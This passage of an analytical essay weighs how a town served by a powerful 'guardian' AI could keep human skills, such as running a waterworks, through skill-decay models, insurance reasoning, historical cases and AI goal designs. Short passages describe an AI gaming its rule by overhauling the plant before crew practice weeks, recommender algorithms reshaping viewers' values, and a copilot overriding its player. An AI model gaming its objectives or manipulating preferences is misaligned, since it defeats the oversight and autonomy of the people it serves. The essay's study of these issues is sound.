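Everything before *bHD* describes learning, which happens at a speed set by *a*. People learn faster when they already know something (*H* + *e*), and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − *H*). The small constant *e*, set at 0.01, lets them relearn a skill they have completely lost. They learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − *D*). The last term, *bHD*, describes forgetting, which happens at a speed set by *b*. People forget faster when they have more skill and when they delegate more.

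In a second equation, people delegate more work when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds their own and when others around them delegate too. As they lose skill, the gap between them and the AI grows, so they delegate still more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps at different values of *K*, where 1 means the AI is as good as a fully skilled person. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 when *K* was 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Skill falls most steeply near a *K* of 0.85, which is the paper's threshold. Changing the other settings moved the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92.

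They describe the threshold as a hypothesis, since it follows from the equations and nobody has observed it. They estimate from exam and coding tests that GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, but accept that these tests may overstate what an AI can do at work. If the threshold is real and the tests are reasonably accurate, skills should already be collapsing in some professions. The evidence on experts doesn't show such a collapse, but it covers a few years at most.

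### What the simulated practice rules achieved

With *K* at 0.9 and no practice rule, average skill ended at 0.159. It rose to 0.218 when people had to do 10% of tasks without AI, 0.305 at 20%, 0.418 at 30% and 0.528 at 40%.

Park and colleagues report that the 20% rule preserves 92% more capability than having no rule. That figure is correct, but average skill under the rule is 0.305, less than a third of full skill, and few towns would want to rely on a waterworks crew with so little skill. The first 10 percentage points of practice added the least to average skill, 0.059, compared with 0.113 for the step from 20% to 30%. A token rule would therefore add little skill for the amount of practice it requires.

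Even these results may be too optimistic for a town with a guardian. The simulated AI could do only 70% of tasks, so people were already doing the other 30%. If they also did everything themselves one day in five, they would do about 44% of the work. A guardian could do every task, so under the same one-day-in-five rule people would do only 20% of the work.

Unplanned failures of the simulated AI raised average skill in the same way as practice rules. Average skill was 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it never failed. A scheduled day without the guardian would give people the same practice with less danger.

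The model also suggests that the rule would have to be permanent. As long as *K* is below 1, a fully skilled person is better than the AI, so if she starts to delegate a little, she has reason to stop. Once the AI matches her, she no longer has that reason, and her independence is no longer stable. A guardian would be far more capable than she is. However skilled people were when the rule ended, they would start to delegate again and lose their skill.

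### How much practice would keep skill steady?

Suppose a mandate simply fixed the share of tasks that people do themselves. Park and colleagues don't work out where skill would settle in that case, but it takes only a short further step from their equation. Call the practice share *p*, so that 1 − *D* = *p* and *D* = 1 − *p*, and ignore the small constant *e*. Skill stops changing when learning equals forgetting:

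*aH*(1 − *H*)*p* = *bH*(1 − *p*)

Dividing both sides by *H* and rearranging gives:

*H* = 1 − *b*(1 − *p*)/(*ap*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). With less practice, people forget faster than they learn at every level of skill and end up with none.

For school mathematics, Park and colleagues estimate that *a* is 0.013 and *b* is 0.004. The minimum practice share is then about 24%.

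| Share of tasks people do themselves | Where skill settles |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 61% | 0.80 |

Putting *e* back changes little. At 20% practice, skill would settle at about 0.04 instead of zero. On these figures, a crew that ran the waterworks one week in four would be almost useless. Reaching a skill level of 0.8 would take about 61% practice, or roughly three weeks in five.

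But the figures are very uncertain. The paper's 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from 0.008 to 0.038. If *b* stays the same, the minimum could be anywhere from about 10% to 33% of the work, and a skill level of 0.8 could require from 34% to 71%.

### Why the percentages don't belong in a rule

Park and colleagues estimated separate forgetting rates for pupils, endoscopists, users of satellite navigation and pilots. They based each rate on a single measured decline. An equation with one adjustable number can reproduce any single result exactly, so these fits don't show whether the equation is right.

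Some of the declines may not be forgetting. The pupils in the Turkish experiment had probably never learned the material. The estimate for endoscopists assumes that AI caused the whole fall in detection at the Polish centres, which is doubtful. The estimate for pilots treats the 38% who failed a task in a simulator as a 38% loss of skill built up over 20 years.

The paper says the rates span a factor of about 25, but it compares a rate per session with rates per week and per month. The endoscopists' rate is about 0.09 per month, more than 40 times the pilots' 0.002. A difference that large suggests that either the single figures are unreliable or no one practice share would suit both jobs.

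The schooling estimate uses much more data, with 102 mathematics results from 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The model accounts for nearly 95% of the variation in the results. Much of that fit may come from starting each country near its own first score, because countries' scores differ from one another far more than they change over time. The model also uses the share of people online in each country as a very rough substitute for the share of work that pupils hand to machines. School reforms, migration and the pandemic could all have lowered scores too. Park and colleagues accept that the data are consistent with their model but don't establish the cause.

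Some of the paper's numbers conflict. The main text reports a skill level of 0.159 for people with no practice rule, but the supplement gives about 0.35 for what seem to be the same conditions. That would be higher than the 0.305 reported for people with a 20% rule.

The claim that lost skill is practically irreversible is also weaker than it sounds. The supplement says that people starting with no skill and no AI would need about 2,000 time steps to regain half of full skill, but solving the equation with the same settings gives about 92. A separate analysis in the main text gives a recovery time of 77.8. In the same model, with *b* at its baseline of 0.03, people who delegated everything would take about 92 steps to fall from a skill level of 0.8 to 0.05. So if the AI were gone, they would regain a useful amount of skill about as fast as they had lost it.

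Perhaps the deepest problem is that the equation measures practice as a share of all tasks, when the number of attempts probably matters more. An operator who starts 20 pumps by hand every week is likely to remember how, whether the plant needs 25 starts a week or 500. Airline pilots keep much of their manual flying skill with little practice. The rarest tasks would need the most attention, because a crew that runs the plant for a quarter of the year might not face any serious faults.

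A fixed percentage also doesn't account for what people have forgotten. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, simulated work with several specialised stages and limited human review to share among them. Assigning reviews according to current skill produced better results than the best schedule fixed in advance, and a simple priority rule kept nearly all of the gain. The simulation measured the output of people and AI together, not unassisted skill, but a mandate could work similarly. It could set a minimum amount of practice for everyone, require tests of the crew without the guardian, and require extra practice in any skills that had declined.

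The model is most useful as a warning that a small amount of practice may not maintain a skill at all. The percentages for each skill would have to come from testing people who have worked without the guardian for different amounts of time.

### How many people does a skill need?

Even if everyone practises enough, a small group may lose a skill as it passes from one generation to the next. Henrich, an anthropologist, modelled this to explain why Tasmanians stopped making some tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools too, but these became rarer from about 8,000 years ago and had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago.

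In the model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them fall short. The typical shortfall is α, and β measures how widely the copies vary. When copies vary a lot, there is a better chance that somebody will surpass the original through luck or experiment. The average skill changes in each generation by:

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows slowly as *N* grows. A larger group is more likely to include an outstanding learner, whom the next generation can then copy. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest group that can keep the skill:

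*N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Henrich illustrates the model with a simpler skill, with an α/β of 7, and a harder one, with an α/β of 9. The simpler skill needs about 616 learners (e^6.423) and the harder one about 4,550 (e^8.423). He estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 suitable learners among some 4,000 people, which would have been enough for the simpler skill but far too few for the harder one. He describes the harder skill as still improving slowly in a group of 4,000, though by his own formula it would already be declining slightly.

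Mesoudi's *Model 9*, a worked tutorial, reproduces the result by computer simulation. It also notes that skill in the model keeps rising or falling without limit. The formula can therefore show whether a group is gaining or losing a skill, but not how much it will have left. The ratios of 7 and 9 are only illustrations. Henrich hoped that experiments would estimate α and β for real tools, and a town would need such estimates for water treatment before it could use the formula.

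### Does population size really matter?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the model works only if people copy the best person available. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. Vaesen (2012) had questioned how selective learners are in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*. His simulations found no link between population size and skill when people copied whatever was most common. When people copied at random, he found a link only within a certain range of population sizes.

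Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that people usually learn from their parents first and later from anyone who does better. Henrich's original paper allowed for this. If people copy the best person only part of the time, skill changes more slowly but the minimum group size stays the same, because his formula assumes that children match their parents on average. If children lost as much skill in copying their parents as in copying an expert, the minimum would be much larger.

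The critics also dispute what happened in Tasmania. Bone points, the only tools Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder. If the model were right, they should have stopped making those first. Henrich and colleagues left this case for a separate paper and argued that little in the wider theory depends on it.

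Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and only two found that population size mattered. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) describes surveys of hunter-gatherers in which environmental risk predicted the complexity of tools better than population density did. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. Mark Collard, the lead author, was also one of the 2016 critics.

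Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies used census counts, although the theory is about how many people share knowledge. A small band that often meets its neighbours may belong to a large pool of learners. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. Their defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can count the people who shared knowledge thousands of years ago.

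The most useful criticism for a mandate is that people can make up for small numbers by practising more. Vaesen and colleagues point out that practice time strongly affects skill, and that specialists can master harder tasks even though fewer people are learning them. Thirty operators who spend much of their working lives running the plant may therefore preserve more skill than 616 people who each try it occasionally.

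### Thirty people in one town

Taken literally, Henrich's formula implies that a group of 30 could keep only skills with α/β below about 4, which are far easier than either of his examples. But unlike prehistoric Tasmania, a town with a guardian has manuals and recordings, which should make copying more accurate. While the guardian works, every generation could also learn from it as the expert, so the crew's skill need not decline. The danger would begin when the guardian failed and crews had only one another to learn from. Thirty people might well be enough to run the plant for the first ten years but too few to pass the skill on for a century.

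A larger crew would leave each person with less practice. If 30 people shared the shifts in the weeks when the plant runs by hand, each would get about 130 hours of practice a quarter. With 60 people, each would get about 65 hours, little more than the minimum for reactor operators, and with 120, about 33. A simulator could make up only some of the difference.

Connecting the crews of different towns would avoid this choice, because each operator could learn from more people without losing any of her practice hours. On Henrich's illustrative figures, 21 towns with 30 operators each would have enough people for the simpler skill, and 152 towns would have enough for the harder one. The crews would have to visit one another often enough to learn who was best at the work. If they relied on the guardian to carry that knowledge between towns, each crew would be isolated again when the guardian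 failed.

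## What does unused human skill cost, and when is it worth paying for?

When thirty operators practise for a failure that never comes, the town gets worse service while they run the plant. Their training also takes time they could have spent on other things. Other people suffer from their mistakes, since a wrong chlorine dose can make the neighbours ill. And the town has to maintain equipment that only people need, such as hand-operated valves, gauges and a simulator.

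Breast cancer screening gives some idea of how much extra work it can take to keep human skills in use. Heydari describes the MASAI trial, in which AI helped decide whether one radiologist or two should read each scan and helped them spot cancers. This took 44.3% less reading than having two radiologists read every scan without AI, and the two approaches found cancer at a similar rate. A hospital that kept the old system to give its radiologists practice would therefore need about 80% more reading. A follow-up found that screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers, so the old system would also miss some cancers that screening with AI would catch.

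The waterworks crew takes less labour. Thirty people who each run the plant one week in four do the work of seven or eight full-time staff. If 10,000 of the town's 20,000 residents have jobs, the crew uses less than 0.1% of the town's labour.

### The insurance rule

The insurance argument can be written as a rule. If *c* is the yearly cost of a skill reserve, *p* is the yearly chance of failure and *L* is the loss that the reserve would avert, the reserve is worth having when:

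*c* < *pL*

For example, if the town would lose 30 years' output in a failure with a reserve and 40 years' output without one, *L* is ten years' output.

Suppose a reserve for water, food, medicine and electricity together costs 1% of what the town produces each year.

| Yearly chance that the guardian fails | Loss the reserve must avert |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 year's output |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 years' output |
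| 1 in 10,000 | 100 years' output |

These figures apply only if the reserve is certain to work. If the crews had only a 50% chance of coping, the loss they were meant to prevent would have to be twice as large for the reserve to be worth paying for.

The condition in the last row may be impossible to meet if only output counts. Economists usually give future output less weight than present output. If they discount it by 3% a year and output doesn't grow, everything the town will ever produce is worth about 33 years of its current output. At a failure chance of 1 in 10,000, a reserve costing 1% of output would cost more than it saved, even if it prevented a permanent collapse.

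A town could still justify keeping its cheapest and most useful skills. If the water crew costs 0.075% of output, in line with its share of the town's labour, and the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, the crew needs to avert a loss of only nine months' output to be worth keeping. It makes sense to apply the rule to each skill separately, so that the cost of the surgeons doesn't count against the water crew.

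Even a reserve that passes this test could be a worse use of the town's money than making the guardian safer. Suppose a failure would cost 30 years' output and a reserve would save 12 years' worth. If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 each year, the reserve is worth 1.2% of output a year, slightly more than it costs. A spare guardian that cost the same and halved the chance of failure would be worth 1.5%.

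This is a good argument for spare guardians if somebody can tell how much they reduce the risk, which is hard because a spare may share a flaw that nobody has thought of. But the town can test its crew by disconnecting the guardian from the waterworks for a week. It is probably sensible to pay for both spares and crews, starting with the cheapest crews.

### When the loss could be extinction

Years of output are a poor measure of the loss if the guardian's failure could kill everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, a reserve that lowered the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives a year on average. If we also count everyone who might be born later, the figure could be millions of times larger. The insurance rule would then justify almost any reserve, including one that took up half of everybody's working life.

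Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism, because a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs every ordinary concern. Nobody can distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in a billion, yet the answer depends on the difference. A tiny chance of harm could also cancel the benefit. For example, teaching more people chemistry might raise the chance of extinction by one in a million.

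Ignoring all chances below some cut-off doesn't work well either, because a thousand small precautions could together make a real difference even if each one's chance of mattering is below the cut-off.

A modest reserve can be justified without such tiny probabilities. A guardian with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year has an 18% chance of failing at some point in the 200 years that Goertzel would give it. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the total rises to 87%. A failure could kill many people through thirst, disease or hunger without killing everyone, and a reserve could prevent some of those deaths. The tiny probability applies only to the claim that the reserve would prevent extinction, so that claim shouldn't decide how large the reserve is.

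### A fixed minimum

A town could avoid estimating the chance of failure by requiring a fixed level of skill at all times. Gan and Gan compare this with the insurance approach in a model of an organisation where people and an automated checker both look for errors. The organisation knows that skills fade, bears all the harm from missed errors, and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its expected costs.

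| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation gives up routine practice entirely, because human skill adds so little while the checker works. This is the right choice by the organisation's own standard, because it saves more in ordinary times than it expects to lose in failures, though that may not comfort the people who live through a failure.

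Gan and Gan then require the organisation to stay able to catch at least half of all errors without the machine checker. This requirement adds about 15% to the organisation's costs with the best checker and nothing with the two weaker ones. Even with this increase, the best checker costs the organisation about a third less in total than the intermediate one. These numbers come from a simulation with invented settings, but they suggest that the savings from a better checker could pay for people to stay in practice.

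People can also make up for some lost skill by being more cautious. In the same simulation, the organisation with the best checker catches 21.5% of errors at the start of a failure if it accepts false alarms in 5% of sound cases, and 50.6% if it accepts them in 20%. An out-of-practice water crew could similarly tell residents to boil their water whenever a test looked odd. This would be a nuisance, but a much smaller burden than training the whole crew to interpret borderline results.

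### Capability and reliability

In Singh and colleagues' model, an AI can improve in capability (how good its output is when it works) or in reliability (how often it works). A firm in the model can give up some output now to build the skills of workers who are worse at the job than the AI.

If workers can't change jobs, the firm values their skill only for when the AI fails. It gives the least skilled workers the most practice, because they improve most for the same effort and their wages rise least as they improve. The firm reduces practice as the AI becomes more reliable. Making the AI more capable doesn't change the amount of practice, because a worker's skill is worth the same during a failure however capable the AI was before it.

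If workers can change jobs and all firms pay the same standard wages, firms compete by offering work that builds skill. They tend to give more practice to the most skilled workers among those still below the AI's level, because these workers reduce output least while practising and extra skill raises their future pay most. In this case, a more capable AI leads to more practice, because workers have more to learn from it.

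When workers can move, a more reliable AI can increase or reduce practice. In one of the paper's examples, firms offer the most practice when the AI fails about half the time. In the model, people learn partly by working with a functioning AI and partly by managing when it fails, so an AI that always works or always fails removes one of the two ways of learning. The peak in practice depends on that assumption, and Singh and colleagues found that it weakens or disappears if people learn in only one of these ways.

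The model also has a discouraging implication for a very reliable guardian. To keep a worker's skill steady, the firm must involve her in this share of the work:

*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the chance that the AI fails, *γ* is how fast skill erodes and *φ* is how fast people learn. In two of the paper's examples, *γ* is 0.3 and *φ* is 0.5. The worker must then take part in 55% of the work if the AI fails half the time, 86% if it fails one time in ten, and 99.8% if it fails one time in 1,000. Scheduled days without the guardian would lower these shares, because they would count as failures in the equation.

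Competition for workers probably wouldn't help the town much. People choose jobs that build skill because skill raises their future pay, and they would care less about pay if the guardian provided everything. The firm would then be left with its other reason for training people, which weakens as the AI becomes more reliable.

### The augmentation trap

People may also give up skill knowingly, even if the AI never fails. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models someone who decides how much of a worker's job to do with AI. The AI raises output immediately, while the worker's skill fades gradually. In the model, a worker who uses AI for half her work eventually falls to half her potential skill.

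In one of the paper's examples, an AI helps novices and experts equally. Suppose a fully skilled worker produces 1 unit a year without AI, and the AI is moderately useful (a boost of 1 on the model's scale). If she knows exactly how her skill will fade and discounts the future at 10% a year, her best choice is to use AI for 12.5% of her work. Her output first rises to 1.11, then drops below 1 after about seven years and settles at 0.98. She still comes out about 1.6% ahead overall because the gains come early and she gives earlier output more weight.

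Caosun and Aral call this a "steady-state loss". They reserve "augmentation trap" for cases where the worker would have been better off over her lifetime without AI. This happens when a manager makes the decision and either cares less about the distant future than the worker does or ignores what her skill would be worth to her elsewhere.

The far-sighted worker's choice is reasonable, since she enjoys the early gain and accepts the later loss. But people born later would get only the loss. If the guardian lasts for centuries, a choice that was reasonable for the first generation could leave every later generation worse off.

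Managers may not notice the loss. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole organisations, where wage savings appear in the accounts but the later cost of being less able to adapt does not. In every version of its model without apprenticeships, the savings are more than ten times the measurable part of that cost, at managers' discount rate.

A guardian AI would probably be capable enough to avoid this trap. In Caosun and Aral's example, if the AI's boost exceeds 2.75, the best choice is to give it all the work. The worker's skill falls to zero, but output stays permanently higher than before AI. Their equation for output leaves out the chance that the AI fails, so it gives no reason to keep anybody in practice. Anyone who accepts that assumption and cares only about output should reject the self-sufficiency mandate as a waste.

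### Who would pay for the reserve?

Even people who agree that a reserve is worth maintaining may not provide one, because of what economists call the free-rider problem. An operator's practice protects all 20,000 residents, so her own share of the benefit is tiny. If each operator considers only her own share, none will practise. Neighbouring towns might also skip the expense and hope to borrow operators in an emergency.

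Singh and colleagues give an example of two otherwise identical firms, one that trains its workers fully and one that doesn't train them at all. Some of the trained workers later move to the second firm, which earns 7.732 per worker, compared with 7.465 for the firm that trained them. The numbers are invented, and competition encourages training in other versions of the model. Still, the example illustrates an old argument by the economist Gary Becker that competitive firms won't pay for skills workers can take elsewhere. Becker expected trainees to bear the cost themselves in return for higher wages later, but a town with a guardian might not offer those higher wages.

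Organisations also underinvest in human skill when others suffer the harm. When Gan and Gan's organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30% of the harm from missed errors, it keeps less than a quarter as much skill and then catches 23% of errors at the start of a failure, instead of 50%.

Future generations would benefit from the reserve too, but they can't contribute to it. The town would therefore need to fund the reserve collectively or oblige the guardian to maintain it. Whether the town could also compel people to join is a separate question.

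### Keeping a skill or relearning it

A town wouldn't need to keep a skill in practice if people could relearn it quickly and cheaply. The American government had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material used in the W76 submarine-launched nuclear warhead. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, describes what happened.

The government had made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. By 2000, when it began planning to refurbish the warheads, almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The factory had also closed, leaving only a small pilot plant. Officials knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks, so they planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant and consider an alternative material.

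They carried out the plan badly. The new factory opened about a year late, work at the pilot plant stopped for a time because the money went elsewhere, and officials put off developing the alternative material until 2007. That March, they found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. The first refurbished warhead was finished a year late, and the programme went $69 million over budget: $22 million to fix Fogbank production, $23 million for the alternative, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

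GAO blamed poor risk management more than the lost knowledge. Letting the skill lapse may have saved money, since $69 million over ten idle years is about $7 million a year, not counting the new factory. The assembly plant did a different kind of work, but its $24 million for a single year on standby shows that keeping skilled people waiting can also be expensive.

Britain's gap in submarine design was more costly. After designing the Vanguard class of nuclear submarines in the 1980s, Britain went years without a comparable project, and many experienced designers had left by the time work on the Astute class began in the 1990s. The shipbuilder eventually needed help from Electric Boat, an American company. By 2009, the first three Astute submarines were £1.35 billion over budget and 57 months late, according to official figures. Lost skill was only part of the reason. The Ministry of Defence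 had also changed how it managed contracts, and the shipyard was adopting new design software.

Both countries relearned under far better conditions than a town would face after its guardian failed. They had working economies and laboratories, and Britain had an ally with experienced designers. They could also wait much longer than a town could go without clean water. The US Navy, for example, kept its old warheads in service for another year by replacing ageing parts.

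Gan and Gan show that a town needs a larger reserve of skill when new training takes time to help. If a crew loses 10% of its skill each week and training takes four weeks to help, a crew that starts at the minimum level falls to about 73% of it by the fourth week. To stay above the minimum throughout, it would have to start about 37% higher. It would need a smaller margin if working during the failure kept its skills up.

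People may also be slow to start relearning. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy their more successful peers and lose skill as they rely on AI. A period of cheap AI can leave them dependent on it even after the price rises again, because they have become worse at working without it. Two populations with the same average skill and the same use of AI can end up in opposite states, depending on whether the skilled people are using AI. A town therefore couldn't tell from its average test score whether it would be able to go back to working without AI.

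A small working plant would usefully supplement the manuals and the few people able to teach skills that the town wouldn't need immediately. The Fogbank programme had a small plant but very few manuals or people who could teach.

### When practice is no sacrifice

These calculations treat the time people spend practising as a loss, but many people like skilled work. They grow vegetables, sail boats and repair old cars even when there are easier ways to get the same result. If an operator would happily spend a week running the waterworks, her enjoyment may be worth more than the output the town gives up. The loss is greatest when people hate the work, so the town has a reason to look for volunteers first. Volunteers might not want to test chlorine at three in the morning, however, so the town may still have to pay people to practise its least popular skills.

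The lost output also matters less in a very rich town. Suppose people's wellbeing rises by the same amount each time their income doubles, and the guardian has made them 100 times richer than they would be without it. One year of poverty after losing the guardian would then reduce their wellbeing as much as giving up 1% of their income for about 460 years. If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, a reserve costing 1% of income would need to save them from only about two years of poverty to be worthwhile, compared with roughly ten years if we count output alone.

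But greater wealth doesn't make mistakes less harmful to the people who suffer them. A rich town could easily afford to let volunteers run its waterworks, with the guardian ready to stop unsafe water from reaching anyone. The town would need a much better reason to let a human surgeon practise on a patient whom the guardian could treat more safely.

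## How could the duty be written into the guardian's goals?

A town that knew exactly which skills its people should keep would still have to get the guardian to maintain them. Regulators can ground a pilot, but nobody could suspend the guardian, so the duty would have to be one of the guardian's own goals. Its designers could give it fixed rules, have it learn what people want, have it increase people's power to affect the world, or give it written guidance like that which developers now write for chatbots.

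### Fixed rules

A fixed rule might reserve certain tasks for people, or require them to run the waterworks by hand one week in four. Residents can easily check that such a rule is being followed by counting the weeks. The rule also stays in force when people grow tired of it.

A list of jobs reserved for people works only if its writers foresee how the town's work will change. Suppose the list reserves the operation of pumps, and thirty years later the town moves its water to tanks on a hill, so that gravity delivers it. The reserved job has disappeared, and the guardian does the new jobs because nobody listed them. Somebody therefore needs the power to amend the list. If the guardian has this power, the rule doesn't bind it. If a majority of residents has it, they can make their lives easier by voting to remove jobs from the list. If nobody has it, their great-grandchildren may have to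 practise on obsolete pumps.

A rule also has to work alongside the guardian's other goals. Russell compares badly stated objectives to the wish of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold without realizing that this would include his food. A guardian told to keep the water safe and to let people run the plant one week in four could overhaul the plant just before each of those weeks. The crew would then learn nothing about faults, because none would occur during their shifts.

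### Learning what people want

Russell's machine, whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, would need no separate rule about holding back help. According to 80,000 Hours, the machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

The guardian could learn what people want by starting with a guess and revising it as it watches them. In Russell's example, a man presses buttons at a cash machine and takes the money. The obvious explanation is that he wants cash. If he then steps back and does it again while somebody films him, he is probably an actor.

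Requests for help are harder to interpret. Suppose the guardian thinks there is an 80% chance that an operator wants to stay able to run the waterworks alone. It assumes that operators who want this ask for help with 60% of faults, and that those who don't care ask with 90%. If she asks for help with ten faults in a row, the guardian's estimate falls from 80% to about 6%. But if it assumes instead that tired operators ask for help with 90% of faults whatever they want in the long run, and she is tired, her ten requests are no evidence either way and the estimate stays at 80%. The numbers are invented, but in this example the guardian's estimate depends heavily on whether its model of people allows for temptation.

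A machine that isn't sure of its objective has a reason to ask people what they want, and it won't necessarily resist when they switch it off. The second advantage matters because the town would need to switch the guardian off regularly to find out what its own crew can do without it.

The design fails if people really come to want dependence. Residents born under the guardian may never have run anything themselves and may see no reason to start. A guardian whose only purpose is to satisfy their preferences would then have no reason to train them, and the town would have no skill reserve even though the guardian was working correctly.

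The machine's help would also make people's behaviour a worse guide to their interests, because the people it learns its purpose from would become less able to judge that purpose. In his introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview, Robert Wiblin asks how children who never have to do anything would become sharp and informed enough to work out what they want from AI.

The machine might even cause the change in preferences. Wiblin describes Russell's concern that algorithms that recommend online videos have learned to increase viewing partly by changing what viewers believe and value, because people with strong, predictable opinions are easier to serve. Similarly, people who want to be looked after could be easier for a guardian to satisfy than people who want to run a waterworks.

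Designers could tell the guardian to follow the preferences of the first generation, or those that people would have after careful reflection. Permanently following the first generation's preferences would amount to a fixed rule, which could become outdated. Reflection is a better standard, but the guardian would have to work out what people would conclude, and the people best able to correct it would be those who still had the skills to be self-sufficient.

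### Measuring people's power to affect the world

A goal that doesn't depend on what people currently want, such as one based on empowerment, would avoid this problem. In AI research, empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the channel capacity between a person's actions and later states of the world. Channel capacity is an engineering term for the most information a line can carry from a sender to a receiver. Here the sender is the person acting, and the receiver is anyone who later tries to work out what she did from the result.

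In symbols, the empowerment of a person in situation *s* is:

*E*(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S*′), where I(*A*; *S*′) = H(*S*′) − H(*S*′ | *A*)

*A* is a series of actions and *S*′ is the situation afterwards. H is uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. H(*S*′) is how uncertain the result is to someone who doesn't know what she did, and H(*S*′ | *A*) is how uncertain it remains once they know. The difference measures how much of the result her actions determine. "Max" means choosing the mix of actions that makes this difference largest.

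An operator with eight switches that each reliably do something different has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ is 8. She has none if all eight open the same valve, or if the result is random whichever switch she presses.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used this measure in *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment") to train assistants that didn't know a person's goal. In one test, a simulated person stood in a grid, surrounded by blocks that only the assistant could move. The researchers compared the empowerment-trained assistant with assistants that tried to infer which square the person wanted to reach. These are the results of 100 trials with the person trapped in the middle of the grid.

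| How the assistant decided what to do | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two possibilities, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two possibilities, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from all the squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the goal worked best when the assistant had a short and correct list of possible goals. Otherwise it sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowering assistant was slower but never left anyone stuck.

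In a second test, 20 people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. They succeeded 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that the researchers had also rewarded for empowerment. In place of the formula, the researchers used a rough measure of empowerment based on how widely the craft's final position varied over ten random continuations. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, because a stable craft in mid-air can still reach many positions. A guardian could similarly keep every option open and never let people commit to one.

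The copilot was running during all those landings, so the result is no evidence that anybody became a better pilot. Du and colleagues want assistants to enable people rather than replace them. In their example, heavy objects block a hallway, and a robot could either clear a path or carry the person through. But their measure doesn't reliably favour clearing the path. If the robot carries her wherever she tells it to, she controls where she ends up as fully as if she had walked, so she has the same number of bits.

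### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace information with goals. They argue that people's actual preferences change and can't be reliably identified from behaviour, so their machine considers a wide range of goals a person might have. For each goal *g*, it estimates the probability *V* that the person would reach it, allowing for human mistakes. Her power is then:

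*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

The sum covers all possible goals. The exponent ζ, which the paper sets to 2, gives extra weight to goals the person can reach reliably. For example, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, but someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at 50% each, has 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

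Because the metric accounts for people's mistakes in choosing, it doesn't reward adding options without limit. The best number to offer is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is how reliably a person picks the option that suits her goal. If ζ is 2, a person with a β of 2 should get about 6 options and one with a β of 3 about 19. A machine could therefore increase people's power by making them better at choosing, which gives it some incentive to teach. Heitzig and Potham expect such a machine to teach useful skills, but they describe this as an intuition.

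In their simpler experiment, a simulated person stood behind a locked door that only a robot could open. The robot learned by trial and error, with the person's long-term power as its goal. In all five runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The door would have stayed open even if the robot had then broken down, so the person's new freedom didn't depend on the robot. But the metric doesn't require this independence, because a robot that stayed beside a locked door and reliably opened it on request would score nearly as well.

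### Sharing power among a whole population

A guardian has billions of people to serve, so it needs some way to add up their power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the theory for whole populations, deriving the formulas from conditions that they think a fair measure should meet. The paper includes no experiments. If *I* is one person's power in bits, the power of the population at a given moment is:

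*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

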